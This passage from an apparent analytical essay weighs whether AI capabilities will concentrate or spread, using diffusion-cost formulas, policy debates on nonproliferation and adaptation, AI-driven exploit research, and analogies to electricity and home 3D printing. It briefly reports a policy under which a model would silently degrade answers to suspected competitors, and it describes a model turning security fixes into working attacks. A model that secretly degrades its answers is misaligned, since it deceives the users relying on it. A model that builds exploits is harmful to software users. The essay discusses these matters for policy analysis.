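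OpenRouter itself says that its panels can't simply replace Fable, because the test included no long tasks, where Fable is strongest. The best panels also depend on the leading companies' models, and a reader of Trask's essay pointed out that those companies could forbid customers from combining their models.

### A research commons

In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, Konwinski argues for deliberately spreading frontier research rather than predicting that it will spread by itself. The essay describes a policy under which Anthropic could silently degrade its model's answers to users who seemed to be training competing systems. Anthropic reversed the policy after criticism, but Konwinski objects that the company thought the decision was its to make. Konwinski proposes a research commons, in which public and philanthropic money would give scientists frontier-scale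 compute without requiring them to join a private laboratory.

Konwinski's precedent is the internet, which stayed open because particular people chose open protocols at the right moment. But an open protocol costs almost nothing to copy, whereas by Konwinski's account a new frontier model costs billions of dollars, and the commons would have to raise that money again for each generation. Konwinski concedes that the commons won't match the largest companies' budgets and hopes that scarcity will push its researchers towards ideas the companies overlook. Such a commons could increase the number of people able to examine and criticize advanced AI. But if compute explains most of the performance at the frontier, as Mertens and colleagues found, it probably wouldn't give everyone access to the best models.

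## The view that leaders stay ahead while each capability spreads later

Both forecasts could be right, because one is mainly about the best model at a given time and the other is about what anybody can eventually get. A few companies might always have the strongest model, while the capabilities of today's strongest model become affordable for small firms and later for individuals. On this view, a government can keep regulating the frontier, but it can't permanently stop any particular capability from spreading.

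Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) explain the reasoning behind this view in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*. Better chips and algorithms keep lowering the cost of training a model to a given level of performance. Training a program to classify the pictures in ImageNet, a standard test collection, with 93% accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 by 2021.

### Access and performance

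Cheaper training lets more developers reach a given level of capability, which Pilz and colleagues call the access effect. It also lets a developer build a better model for the same money, which they call the performance effect. They imagine a company that spends heavily to advance the frontier, a firm with a moderate budget and an individual with a small one. At first none can build a model with capability X. As training gets cheaper, the company reaches X first, then the firm, then the individual. By then the same fall in training costs has let the company build a much better model.

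A leading company's advantage shrinks as performance nears a ceiling, as in the diminishing-returns model of Gundlach and colleagues. Programs that read handwritten digits passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, and after that, spending more added almost no accuracy. But in a contest such as automated share trading, even a slight lead can be very profitable.

The example assumes that budgets stay constant and that everyone benefits equally from better algorithms. In practice, the leaders' budgets have grown faster than others', and the leaders publish less than they used to. OpenAI described the architecture, data and algorithms of GPT-2 in 2019 but released almost no such details about GPT-4 in 2023. Pooling many people's computers might bring more developers within reach of a given level of capability, but Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025) point out in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*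 that the largest companies can usually adopt the same techniques. They expect those companies to keep leading.

### How long the delay lasts

Suppose it costs K to train the first model with a certain capability, and that this cost then falls by a factor r every year. After t years it is K/r^t. A developer with a budget B can afford it once K/r^t has fallen to B, which happens at

t = ln(K/B) / ln(r)

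If K is $1 billion, B is $1 million and r is 4, the delay is ln(1,000)/ln(4), or about five years.

A value of 4 roughly matches past progress. Pilz and colleagues report that AI chips' operations per dollar doubled about every two years, while the compute needed to reach the ImageNet standard halved every nine months. Together, these trends cut the cost of training by a factor of about 3.6 each year. The fall from $1,000 to $5 over four years implies a yearly factor of 3.8. GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million to train in 2020, and two years later the company Mosaic claimed to match it for a tenth of the price, which implies about 3.2.

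| Developer's budget | Delay if r = 3 | Delay if r = 4 | Delay if r = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 million | 2.1 years | 1.7 years | 1 year |
| $10 million | 4.2 years | 3.3 years | 2 years |
| $1 million | 6.3 years | 5.0 years | 3 years |
| $1,000 | 12.6 years | 10.0 years | 6 years |

*All rows assume that the first model with the capability cost $1 billion to train.*

Because the formula is logarithmic, large differences in cost or budget change the wait fairly little. At r = 4, a policy that doubled a developer's costs would delay it by only six months. The leaders' growing budgets matter more over the long run. If the cost of the first model with each new capability triples every year, a developer with a fixed budget still gets every capability eventually, but the wait gets about 0.8 years longer with each year's new capabilities.

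All this assumes that each developer has to train its own model. Once someone publishes the weights of a model with the capability, nobody else needs to pay for training, so everyone's delay shrinks to the time between the first such model and the open one. If a leader releases its own model after 18 months, a person with $1,000 waits 18 months instead of ten years. A developer behind the leaders could also be the one to publish. On the table's figures, one with $100 million could train an equivalent model after 20 months and release it. Access then depends on the budget of the richest developer willing to publish and the cost of the hardware to run the model.

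This happened in 2026 with the ability to break into computers. In April Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it described as the first model able to build sophisticated attacks on software from start to finish by itself, and gave access only to selected organizations. About five months later, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reported that an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Z.ai was also strong at this. The paper comes from Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, but few people seem to dispute the finding. At r = 4, costs fall by less than half in five months. If Z.ai had only waited for training to get cheaper, it would still have needed more than half of Anthropic's budget, so falling costs probably aren't the whole explanation.

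### What to do with the delay

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Helen Toner distinguishes two kinds of policy target. A frontier target is whichever models are currently the most capable. A fixed-capability target is every model that can do a particular thing, such as help a novice attack a power grid. Toner thinks export controls on chips can realistically limit who builds the largest computing clusters, but can't stop somebody from stacking eight chips in a basement.

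Preventing terrorists from misusing AI is a fixed-capability target. Toner is replying to a proposal to keep dangerous models from malicious actors indefinitely by tracking advanced chips, securing weights against theft and building safeguards into models. On the illustrative figures, officials enforcing it would at first have to watch only billion-dollar projects, then million-dollar ones after five years, and anyone with $1,000 after ten. Some of this spread has already happened at lower levels of capability. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) cites a count of 29 organizations that had trained models with more compute than GPT-3 four years after GPT-3 appeared.

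Toner compares this to a world in which a nuclear bomb needs less uranium every year, until inspectors have to monitor anyone with a large plot of land because soil naturally contains a little. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* says that real nuclear controls have required a treaty, an international inspectorate, decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation, and that they were enforceable only because weapons depend on enriched uranium. Toner concludes that a permanent ban on dangerous AI capabilities would grow more invasive and less effective as those capabilities got cheaper.

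Toner's alternative is to treat the delay as an "adaptation buffer", a limited period in which people know what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare for it. Developers can lengthen the buffer by delaying open-weight versions of new capabilities, and researchers can make it start earlier by forecasting dangerous capabilities before any model has them. Toner may disagree with advocates of nonproliferation less than it seems. Toner finds that many of them, when pressed, want to delay open releases by only a year or two, because they expect AI to advance so fast that a longer ban would be pointless.

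Preparation can interrupt an attack at several points. Bernardi and colleagues give the example of a criminal who uses AI to write convincing emails that trick a company's staff into giving access to its files. The company can make its employees' contact details harder to find, so the criminal has fewer people to write to. It can train staff to recognize such emails and let very few employees open the most sensitive files. It can also keep false documents on its servers to make what the criminal steals less useful. These measures work no matter whose model wrote the emails, so they remain useful after the model has spread.

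Society's adaptations also take time and money. Pedestrian deaths in the United Kingdom fell partly because people became more careful, but also because of speed limits and safety campaigns, which somebody had to organize. In June 2026 the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, called for a "whole-of-society response" to AI-assisted cyberattacks (Fadilpašić, *'Act now'*, 2026). The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes existing efforts to make society more resilient to AI as "uneven and largely untested".

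Toner acknowledges that the buffer may be too short. Several dangerous capabilities might arrive within a few years, while governments were still preparing for the first. Someone might also discover a technique that makes models people already have much better at hacking, leaving hardly any delay. Toner is less hopeful that adaptation would work against an AI system that escaped human control, because people have long experience with dangerous tools but none with machines more capable than they are.

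### Attackers and defenders

The main objection to relying on adaptation, which Pilz and colleagues raise themselves, is that some harms require only a fixed level of capability, and at that level attack may be far easier than defence. For example, somebody might use a model that predicts protein behaviour to design a toxic agent, and even a considerably better model might not find a cure. In that case, being two years ahead wouldn't help the defenders much.

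Biology also weakens the assumption that the largest developers will discover each danger first. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's protein-structure model, took about a thousandth of the compute that GPT-3 did. A small laboratory could build a specialized model of that size without any earlier warning from the largest developers.

The usual reply is that defenders will have the stronger models first. They can use these models to find and repair weaknesses before attackers have comparable ones, and even when models stop improving, a rich defender can run many more copies than an attacker can. Pilz and colleagues think this could work in computer security, though defenders would have a much larger lead over an individual than over a hostile state. Defenders may also need permission to act inside other people's networks, or to read private messages to detect manipulation.

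Toner only partly accepts the reply and prefers a broader set of defences, many of which need no AI. For biology, these include stockpiling protective equipment, watching for outbreaks and checking orders to companies that make DNA. An attacker with an excellent model still needs materials, so a defender can block the attack without finding a cure. Pilz and colleagues say governments may have to restrict the capability itself where no defence looks workable. That would bring back all the difficulties of nonproliferation and, judging by the formula, would mostly delay the capability's spread.

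Computer security has provided a first test. In April 2026, Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to roughly 50 organizations so that they could repair important software before attackers had similar models. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 more in June. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update from late May, reports that the early partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, and that checking, disclosing and repairing them had become the bottleneck. The security writer Bruce Schneier objected in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* that almost none of the flaws had been repaired and that Anthropic was withholding the details needed to judge its data. Defenders had a several-month head start in finding flaws, but users are safer only once the flaws are fixed.

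Publishing a fix can help attackers for a while. For *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) gave GLM-5.3 security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet delivered to users. The model turned them into working attacks on all six versions tested, for about $1,000 of computing each, after preparations that cost more than $100,000. A similar effort against Google's Chrome failed. They draw no conclusion about whether AI favours attackers overall, but they recommend delivering fixes sooner and keeping them private until then. The defenders' advantage here therefore depends less on having a better model than on updating everyone's software quickly.

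Lambert (2026) argues in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* that the danger was exaggerated. Over a month after the release of GLM-5.3's weights, Lambert had written that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Mythos had been open from the start. A wave of critical flaws in widely used software followed, which some people called "Black October". Lambert now doubts the word "fine", but still expects a turbulent and expensive period of repairs rather than a collapse, partly because finding a flaw is only one of several steps in a successful attack. Events so far fit that expectation. They also fit the idea that the head start worked, since defenders had been using Mythos Preview for months before attackers could download anything similar. Nobody can know what an open release in April would have done.

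## Whether small units can match large ones on cost: home power

The argument that AI will stay concentrated depends on large producers having lower costs than small ones. Electricity is a good test of that kind of claim because small generators came first. Thomas Edison's system placed them close to their users, in factory basements and city neighbourhoods (Clement, *Micropower*, 2001). American manufacturers strongly preferred to run their own power plants at the start of the 20th century, but by 1918 they were buying power from central stations. *Historical Cases for Contemporary Electricity Decisions* (Cohn, 2020) attributes the change to operating costs, new technology, shortages, the First World War and "fashion".

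### Load factor and diversity

Samuel Insull ran the electricity company that came to dominate Chicago. Part of his advantage came from larger generators. In a 1916 lecture to engineers, *The Progress of Economic Power Generation and Distribution*, he reported that generating units had grown from 160 kilowatts in 1887 to 35,000 in 1915. Over roughly the second half of that period, his company cut the coal it burned per kilowatt-hour from about seven pounds to 2.7.

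Insull's other advantage came from serving many customers together, and he would have had it even if his generators had been no better than anyone else's. A supplier that can't store electricity needs enough equipment to meet the highest demand of the year, and it pays interest on that equipment year-round. The load factor is average demand divided by peak demand. At a load factor of 40%, the equipment produces only 40% of what it would if demand stayed at its peak. But customers reach their peaks at different hours, which engineers call diversity, so their combined peak is lower than the sum of their separate peaks.

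Suppose a factory, a streetcar line and a group of homes each need 100 kilowatts at their busiest.

| Demand (kilowatts) | 6 am–noon | Noon–6 pm | 6 pm–midnight | Midnight–6 am | Average | Peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factory | 80 | 100 | 20 | 0 | 50 | 100 |
| Streetcar line | 100 | 60 | 30 | 10 | 50 | 100 |
| Homes | 20 | 20 | 100 | 20 | 40 | 100 |
| All three together | 200 | 180 | 150 | 30 | 140 | 200 |

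If three customers each generate their own power, they need 300 kilowatts of equipment between them. Their combined demand averages 140 kilowatts, so the overall load factor is 47%. A central station can serve all three with 200 kilowatts, a third less equipment, at a load factor of 70%. It can also afford to charge very low rates to a customer whose demand falls mostly outside its peak, as Insull did with Chicago's streetcar companies.

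Insull estimated that his company had 46% of the possible business in Chicago and a load factor of 40 or 41%. If it had all of the business, he expected the load factor to be 50 to 60%, which would cut the cost of interest and depreciation by about a third. For the settled parts of the whole country, he estimated that the separate peaks added up to 68–70 million horsepower, while the combined peak was about 47 million. He also described a city where demand peaked in the afternoon, while demand in the surrounding area, served by a different supplier, peaked in the morning, so each supplier had idle machines when the other was busiest.

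Insull was promoting his own company, and costs weren't the only reason it grew. He had also bought up competitors and obtained exclusive rights to important equipment. Even so, private plants in Chicago had 264,500 kilowatts of business in 1916, compared with his company's 338,000. Insull accepted public regulation of his own business, and he thought regulators might one day order the owners of private plants to stop wasting money on them.

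The arithmetic of diversity is sound whoever made the argument, and demand was growing quickly. *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) describes how factories replaced steam engines, shafts and belts with electric motors on individual machines between 1880 and 1930. But a factory with steady demand around the clock gained little from pooling. Knowledge Problem's *The central station and the isolated plant* makes the general point that central stations could have better economics overall without being the better choice for every customer.

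### Three forecasts of small-scale power

In August 2000 *The Economist* announced the "dawn of micropower" and an "electric revolution". Micropower meant generators of up to ten megawatts near the people using the electricity. The Worldwatch Institute, an environmental research group, wrote that the large-scale model appeared to be collapsing. Clement reports that venture capital for micropower and related businesses grew from under $30 million in 1995 to over $1 billion in 2000. Much of the excitement was about fuel cells, which produce electricity by a chemical reaction, and microturbines, which are about the size of a refrigerator. Most of these ran on natural gas, which had just become much more expensive.

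Small generators did find some customers who needed power sooner or more reliably than the grid could supply it. A typical gas well in Montana or Wyoming earned about $1,000 a day, so waiting three or four months for a power line could delay $100,000 of revenue. A microturbine let pumping start at once. A bank in Omaha installed fuel cells after calculating that an hour without power would cost it $6 million. But for ordinary customers, micropower usually cost more than power from a large plant.

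The US Department of Energy expected small generators to make up only 1% of the country's capacity, or about 13 gigawatts, by 2020. This forecast was much closer to the truth than enthusiasts' predictions of a revolution, but it was too low. By the end of 2025, small-scale solar alone had reached almost 60 gigawatts. Neither the enthusiasts nor the department foresaw how cheap solar panels would become.

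The next forecasts came from the Rocky Mountain Institute (RMI), an American energy research group. Bronski, Creyts and colleagues (2014), in *The Economics of Grid Defection*, estimated when customers in five places could leave the grid without paying more or accepting less reliable power. Each customer would have solar panels and batteries, and businesses would also have a diesel generator for occasional use. These are the dates from their base case:

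| Place | Businesses | Homes |
|---|---|---|
| Honolulu, Hawaii | Before 2014 | 2022 |
| Westchester, New York | 2025 | 2049 |
| Los Angeles, California | 2031 | 2037 |
| Louisville, Kentucky | 2047 | None by 2050 |
| San Antonio, Texas | 2047 | None by 2050 |

RMI warned that what the industry calls a death spiral could get utilities into trouble long before most customers left. If a utility pays $100 million a year for its wires and power plants and sells a billion kilowatt-hours, its fixed costs are 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. If fuel costs another 5 cents, it has to charge 15 cents. When customers install solar panels and buy 20% less, the same fixed costs come to 12.5 cents per kilowatt-hour, and the price rises to 17.5 cents. At that price, more people find solar worthwhile. If sales fall by another 20%, the price reaches about 20.6 cents, and the customers who can't afford panels are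 left paying for most of the grid.

A year later, Bronski, Creyts and colleagues (2015) wrote in *The Economics of Load Defection* that the number of customers who would disconnect was "probably small". They thought people were far more likely to keep their connection and buy less power. With the grid as a backup, a household needs fewer panels and a smaller battery, so the investment pays off sooner. This is Insull's argument again, since a house off the grid needs enough equipment for its own worst day, while connected houses can share.

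The 2015 projections still had customers buying much less electricity from the grid. For a typical commercial customer in Westchester, the grid would supply about 25% of the electricity in the cheapest combination by around 2030 and less than 5% by 2050. In the northeastern states, utilities could lose up to half of their residential sales and 60% of their commercial sales by 2030, a total of about 141 terawatt-hours (141 billion kilowatt-hours) a year. These were upper limits, because they assumed that customers would adopt the cheapest option as soon as it became available, which many people don't do even when the savings are clear.

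### What American solar became

| US electricity in 2025 | Terawatt-hours | Share of total | Growth since 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small-scale solar | 93 | 2.1% | 11% |
| Utility-scale solar | 296 | 6.5% | 34% |
| All sources | 4,522 | 100% | 3% |

The solar figures come from Peterson and Francis (2026), *Wind and solar generated a record 17% of U.S. electricity in 2025*, and the total comes from pv magazine, a trade publication. Small-scale solar nationwide produced about two-thirds of the electricity that RMI thought the Northeast alone might stop buying by 2030. Four years remain, but the gap between large plants and small systems is growing, with large plants adding roughly eight times as much solar generation in 2025. The U.S. Energy Information Administration expects utility-scale solar to reach 424 terawatt-hours in 2027 (*Solar power generation drives electricity generation growth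 over the next two years*, 2026).

American utilities have not entered a death spiral either, because that would require falling sales. According to pv magazine, electricity demand grew by only 1% in total between 2005 and 2021 but has risen 8.7% since. Utilities can therefore spread their fixed costs over more electricity, even though some homes are buying less.

RMI was right about how households would use batteries. After California cut its payments for exported solar power in 2023, the share of new home systems there that included a battery rose from 14% to 57% in a year. The share was 85% in Hawaii but still below 5% in most states, according to Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's *U.S. Distributed Solar and Storage* (2025). The median home battery holds 13.5 kilowatt-hours, about half of what a typical American home uses in a day, which is enough to cover an evening of high electricity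 prices but not a week of cloudy weather.

Amory Lovins, who co-founded RMI and had argued for small-scale energy since the 1970s, replied to critics that they were undercounting micropower. He included plants that produce both heat and electricity, often at factories, along with all renewable sources except large hydroelectric dams. Official statistics can easily miss generators behind a customer's meter. They also set a lower size limit for small plants. The U.S. Energy Information Administration's *Electricity generation, capacity, and sales in the United States* classifies any plant of at least one megawatt as utility-scale, while in 2000 the term micropower included ten-megawatt plants.

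The reply is a fair criticism of the statistics, but it doesn't show that the forecast of home power was right. The official estimate would have to be too low by a factor of more than five for small-scale solar to supply even 10% of American electricity. Lovins's definition also includes wind and solar farms that cover many square kilometres and belong to large companies. Their success shows that many small, mass-produced machines can replace a few huge ones. That is an important change in how the industry builds power plants, but it doesn't determine who owns the machines or where they are installed.

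### Why small panels favour large plants

Solar power has economies of scale, even though large plants and houses use much the same panels and a panel doesn't become more efficient in a larger array. In 2024 large American plants cost an average of $1.22 per watt (Seel, Mulvaney Kemp and colleagues, 2025, *U.S. Utility-Scale Solar*), while the median home system cost $3.50 per watt in cash. At those prices, a typical 7.2-kilowatt home system costs about $25,000, and the same capacity in a large plant costs under $9,000.

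Most of the difference comes from costs other than the panels. The large plants completed in 2024 averaged about 160 megawatts, the same capacity as 22,000 typical home systems. To build that capacity on houses, companies have to find 22,000 customers, and many of the people they approach will say no. For each house, they have to inspect the roof, design a system for it, deal with the local permit office, send a crew and arrange a grid connection. A solar farm needs only one large permit and one large grid connection, though both can take years, and its workers can repeat the same task along rows of identical equipment.

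Financing adds to the difference. Households that borrowed paid a median of $4.70 per watt, partly because installers include loan fees in the price. The extra $1.20 per watt is almost as much as the total cost per watt of a large plant. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory also finds clear economies of scale among businesses, schools and farms, where the median price of large systems is about $2 per watt lower than that of small ones.

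Large plants also generate more electricity per panel. Almost all new ones have motors that turn the panels to follow the sun, which few roofs allow. In the sunniest regions, plants produce 31% of what they would if they ran at full power all the time, and Seel and colleagues attribute more than five of those percentage points to tracking. As these advantages became clear, the average project grew fivefold in eight years.

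A home solar system can still be a sensible purchase because a household that buys power from the grid pays for delivery as well as generation. Power from a new large solar farm costs about 6 cents per kilowatt-hour to produce before tax credits. Suppose delivery adds 12 cents, so the household pays 18 cents. If a rooftop panel produces power for 14 cents, that is more than twice the solar farm's cost, but the household still saves 4 cents on each kilowatt-hour it uses itself. This helps explain why millions of Americans have bought panels even though large plants are cheaper. But most of the cost of the wires remains when the household buys less, so other customers will have to cover some of its saving unless the utility changes its prices.

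Where small systems did spread, companies increasingly owned them. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory found that the share of new home systems with a third-party owner rose from 26% in 2023 to 43% in 2024, somewhat below the figure that Mayer Brown cites. Lower-income households are more likely to use third-party ownership, so it has also brought solar to people who might not otherwise have had it. After the tax credit for households that buy their own systems ended, home installations fell. They were 12% lower in the second quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, according to the *Solar Market Insight Report Q3 2026* (2026) from SEIA, the American solar industry's trade association. California and Illinois led the market, helped by high rates of third-party ownership and rising electricity prices.

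### Australia and Pakistan

Home solar doesn't have to cost as much as it does in America. In Australia a system costs much less per watt, and about a third of homes have one. Both countries can buy cheap panels on the same world market, so most of the difference must lie in labour, sales, permits and finance. Australian installers generally face simpler approvals, and they spend less on persuading people where many neighbours already have panels. Subsidies and plenty of sunshine have also helped.

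The Australian case is strong evidence that the American cost gap isn't inevitable. Much of the apparent economy of scale in the United States is the cost of a slow process, which a government and a competitive industry can make cheaper. The Australian case also shows that home solar can become ordinary in a rich country with a reliable grid. But nearly all of these homes remain connected to that grid, and control hasn't spread as widely as ownership. Since 2020, South Australia has required that new home systems can be turned off remotely at the grid operator's direction in an emergency when they are producing too much.

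Pakistan came closer to what RMI had described, though without a plan. Its grid was expensive and unreliable. Electricity tariffs rose 155% in three years, according to the World Resources Institute, an environmental research organization, while overcapacity in Chinese factories cut the price of panels by nearly half. The government had also exempted panels from import duties and sales taxes until mid-2025. Households, farmers and factories bought so many that between 2019 and 2025 the country imported more solar capacity than the combined capacity of all its power plants. Only 0.7 gigawatts of it went into large grid-connected plants.

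Installers in Pakistan faced little of the costly selling and paperwork that American installers do. Small traders carried panels into rural areas, and many technicians learned to install them from neighbours, YouTube and WhatsApp groups. People could see that the family next door had cut its bill to almost nothing. Nobody knows exactly how much capacity is in use, so Lovins's complaint about undercounting is much stronger for Pakistan than for the United States.

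Some of these panels replaced other small machines rather than grid power. Pakistan has at least 1.5 million irrigation wells with powered pumps, and about 80% of them ran on diesel without a grid connection. When the government withdrew diesel subsidies, solar pumps became much cheaper to run than diesel ones. Other panels supplied homes in remote areas that had never had grid electricity, so they took no business from a central utility.

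But the utilities lost a lot of sales elsewhere. Farms bought 34% less electricity from the grid in 2024. Industrial demand fell by about 10% between the 2023 and 2024 financial years, though Pakistan's economic crisis may explain part of that. The utilities still owed fixed payments to idle power plants, and the country had to repay debts on those plants in dollars. As the customers who paid the most bought less, rates rose for those who remained. The World Resources Institute reports that analysts see this as a potential death spiral.

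In February 2026 Pakistan ended net metering, which had paid solar owners more for the electricity they exported to the grid than the cost of the fuel it saved. The World Resources Institute thinks that this change and taxes on imported panels are unlikely to reverse the trend toward solar, and that conflicting policies may push more people off the grid. In RMI's 2015 analysis of the United States, Bronski and colleagues similarly expected that abolishing net metering would only delay utilities' loss of sales, and that high fixed charges might eventually persuade customers to disconnect.

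Pakistan has so far decentralized most of its solar hardware and ownership, but most Pakistanis with a grid connection still need it after sunset. The country imported 17 gigawatts of panels in 2024 but only about 1.25 gigawatt-hours of lithium-ion batteries, which could store less than five minutes of those panels' full output. Battery imports are growing, and cheaper batteries could weaken the utilities much further.

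### What a small unit has to beat

The same kind of panel had very different effects in these three countries, so the technology alone didn't decide who would own it. In the United States, the grid worked well enough that few people wanted to leave it, and home systems cost so much to sell and install that most of the growth went to large plants. Australians removed much of that cost. In Pakistan, grid power was so expensive and unreliable that even a system that stopped at sunset was an improvement. In all three countries, a home system only had to beat the price and quality of the power the utility delivered, not a large plant's cost of generating it.

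This makes the production-cost argument for concentration in AI less decisive. A company that serves millions of people can keep its chips busy, as Insull kept his generators busy, so it will probably have lower running costs than someone whose own machine sits idle overnight. But customers will compare their own machine with the price they pay for the service and any outages or restrictions. A company that charges far more than its costs, or refuses work that customers consider legitimate, could push them towards running their own models even if those models are worse.

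Pakistan's households still depended on huge Chinese factories for their panels, and the government could tax the panels at the border. A person who runs an open-weight model likewise depends on whoever trains the next one. The electricity record therefore leaves two questions about AI open. One is how poor or expensive the companies' service would have to become before large numbers of people ran their own models. The other is whether anyone would keep supplying them with models good enough to be worth running.

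## Whether people want to run the machine themselves: desktop manufacturing

A solar panel needs almost no attention once it is on the roof, but making things at home requires someone to find or draw a design, load the material, start the machine and clean up the result. People who forecast desktop manufacturing expected these chores to shrink until almost anyone would do them. They also expected small machines to escape the economies of scale that had put most private power plants out of business.

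### The forecasts

Neil Gershenfeld, a physicist at MIT, set out the idea in his book *Fab* (2005). According to the Kirkus review, he pictured home fabrication systems as common as home computers. That June, *The Economist*, as quoted by the Foresight Institute, reported his view that fabricators would move from factories "into every home". Desktop machines that build objects from molecules would follow within 20 years, or by 2025.

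Gershenfeld meant that people would make things inside their own houses. CNNMoney (2006) contrasted this with drawing a product on a PC and sending the plans to a plant in China. Someone who wanted a dining chair would design it, press "print" and watch a machine at home make it from a tray of wood. Karagianis, writing for MIT, used the example of a toaster.

The economic argument came from *The Economist*, whose *Print me a Stradivarius* (2011) said that 3D printing makes a single item as cheap to produce as each of thousands, and so "undermines economies of scale". Markillie's *A third industrial revolution* (2012) gave the example of a hammer made to a customer's own design. A factory would charge thousands of dollars for one, because it would first have to make a mould, but a printer costs the same to set up for one object as for as many as fit inside it. Markillie was writing mostly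 about factories and granted that printers couldn't yet make a car or an iPhone. The Economist's accompanying editorial, *The third industrial revolution* (2012), went further, forecasting that printers might in time make almost anything anywhere, "from your garage to an African village", but it gave no date.

Chris Anderson, then the editor of *Wired*, published *Makers* the same year. In an interview with Knowledge at Wharton, he said that "you don't need skills because the machine does all the work", and that printers were where the Macintosh had been in 1984 or 1985. He expected an explosion of "micro factories" within ten years. But he also pointed out that people could upload a design to a manufacturing service and order one copy or 10,000 without owning a printer, which was close to the arrangement Gershenfeld had ruled out.

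The boldest forecasts came from people selling printers. When MakerBot launched a $2,200 model in October 2012, its chief executive, Bre Pettis, claimed that using it required no specialist knowledge, according to Dezeen's *3D printing is "bringing the factory back to the individual"* (2012). In 2014 Pettis predicted a printer in every American home within five years. This forecast is the easiest to test, though it comes from Mic's *What's Next For 3-D Printing, From the Man Who's Making It Happen*, an advertising feature made with Cadillac. Avi Reichental, who ran the rival company 3D Systems, told IndustryWeek that there would be a printer in every room, and that the cost per item would be the same for making one as for making millions.

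### What people bought

The industry sold only 72,503 desktop printers in 2013, according to the Mic feature, and 60% of MakerBot's sales were to professionals such as designers, architects and engineers. Stratasys, a maker of industrial printers, bought MakerBot that year. By 2015 MakerBot had closed its shops and laid off about a fifth of its staff. Pettis and Reichental left their posts, and TCT Magazine's *The Death of Consumer 3D Printing* suggests they left because of the dream of a printer in every home. It also quotes an analyst who thought the big vendors were struggling because smaller companies charged less.

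Price can't have been the main obstacle for long. In 2018 Reichental told Davies, in *Leaders of the New School*, that people could buy a printer for $198. But he also said he had been "totally wrong" about printers moving into the home. They had instead gone to schools, libraries and small engineering firms.

Cheap printers of that period still needed a lot of adjusting. Lucia (2026), in *How Bambu Lab Turned 3D Printing Into a Consumer Hit*, writes that desktop printing often required users to become "repair technicians". In 2022 Bambu Lab, a Shenzhen company founded by former employees of the drone maker DJI, launched a printer that calibrated itself and used cameras and laser sensors to watch for faults. The company's website of ready-made designs had about 10 million monthly users by the end of 2025. Competitors improved their machines too, and sales grew quickly. China exported about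 535,000 printers in 2017 and 5.03 million in 2025, mostly desktop models, according to customs data in *China's 5 Million-Printer Export Year Signals Desktop AM at Scale*. CONTEXT's *Quarterly Global Industrial 3D Printer Shipments Surge* (2026) reports that worldwide shipments of printers costing less than $2,500 were 39% higher in the first quarter of 2026 than a year earlier.

These are large numbers for what was once a hobby, but far too small to put a printer in every home. About 1.95 million of the printers exported in 2025 went to the United States, which has roughly 130 million households. Even if Americans had bought that many in each of the past five years, and each had gone to a different home, more than 90% of homes would have none. By comparison, manufacturers shipped 17.2 million ordinary printers and copiers in the second quarter of 2026, according to IDC's *Hardcopy Peripherals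 Market Insights* (2026), and that market is shrinking.

Printing is also a tiny part of manufacturing. Companies that sell 3D printers, materials and printing services took in roughly $15 billion in 2024, about 0.1% of the more than $16 trillion of value that manufacturers added worldwide. The two figures don't measure quite the same thing, since the first misses much of what companies print for themselves, but even ten times as much printing would come to only about 1%.

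The printers come from large factories. Four Chinese companies shipped 88% of the cheaper models in the first quarter of 2026, and about 85% of China's printer exports in 2025 came from Guangdong province. *Creality's Listing* (Xu, 2026) reports that Creality, Bambu Lab's main rival, has three production bases covering more than 260,000 square metres.

### The cost of one plastic part

Suppose a household wants a plastic wall bracket that weighs 50 grams and takes three hours to print. These are illustrative costs:

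| Item | Cost per bracket |
|---|---|
| Plastic, at $20 a kilogram | $1.00 |
| Wear on a $400 printer that lasts 4,000 hours | $0.30 |
| Electricity | $0.05 |
| Failed prints, if one attempt in ten fails | $0.15 |
| Ten minutes of the owner's time, at $15 an hour, to start the print, remove it and trim it | $2.50 |
| **Total** | **$4.00** |

A moulding plant pays, say, $10,000 for a steel mould and then 40 cents for each bracket, including the plastic, the machine and labour. If it makes *n* brackets, each costs $0.40 + $10,000/*n*. That comes to $100.40 each for a hundred, $10.40 for a thousand and 50 cents for 100,000. The two methods cost the same when

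*n* = mould cost / (printed cost − moulded cost) = 10,000 / (4.00 − 0.40) ≈ 2,800

If the owner's time is free, a printed bracket costs $1.50 and the break-even rises to about 9,100 brackets. Designing the bracket might take two hours, or another $30, but the plant needs a design too, so this doesn't change the result. One home printer would have to print continuously for 350 days to make 2,800 brackets, and it would wear out less than halfway through.

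Companies that do this work give similar figures. EnhancePD, a design firm, puts the break-even for most consumer parts between 300 and 3,000 units. A 5-gram clip that costs $4.50 to print and 9 cents to mould, with a $12,000 mould, breaks even at about 2,700. A 600-gram storage tote breaks even at only about 310, even though its mould costs $55,000, because the cost of printing rises with the amount of plastic while the cost of moulding hardly does. Orion Design gets 376 for its example but warns that this assumes a stable design, since changes could force the company to scrap the early parts. Shapeways, a printing service, points out that the calculation also leaves out the cost of storing moulded parts and the risk of not selling them.

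Although a household needs only one bracket, far below any of these break-even points, it doesn't have to pay for the mould alone. If 100,000 other people want the same bracket, a shop might sell it for $3 and still make a profit. At that price, someone who downloads a free design and enjoys printing saves $1.50 by making the bracket at home. Someone who values their time at $15 an hour loses $1, or $31 if they also have to design the bracket.

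Printing one object costs about as much per item as printing thousands, as the forecasters said. But for most things people buy, mass production had already brought the cost per item below the cost of printing. Home printing is cheaper when too few other people want the same object for mass production to lower its cost, or when the shop charges far more than the object costs to make.

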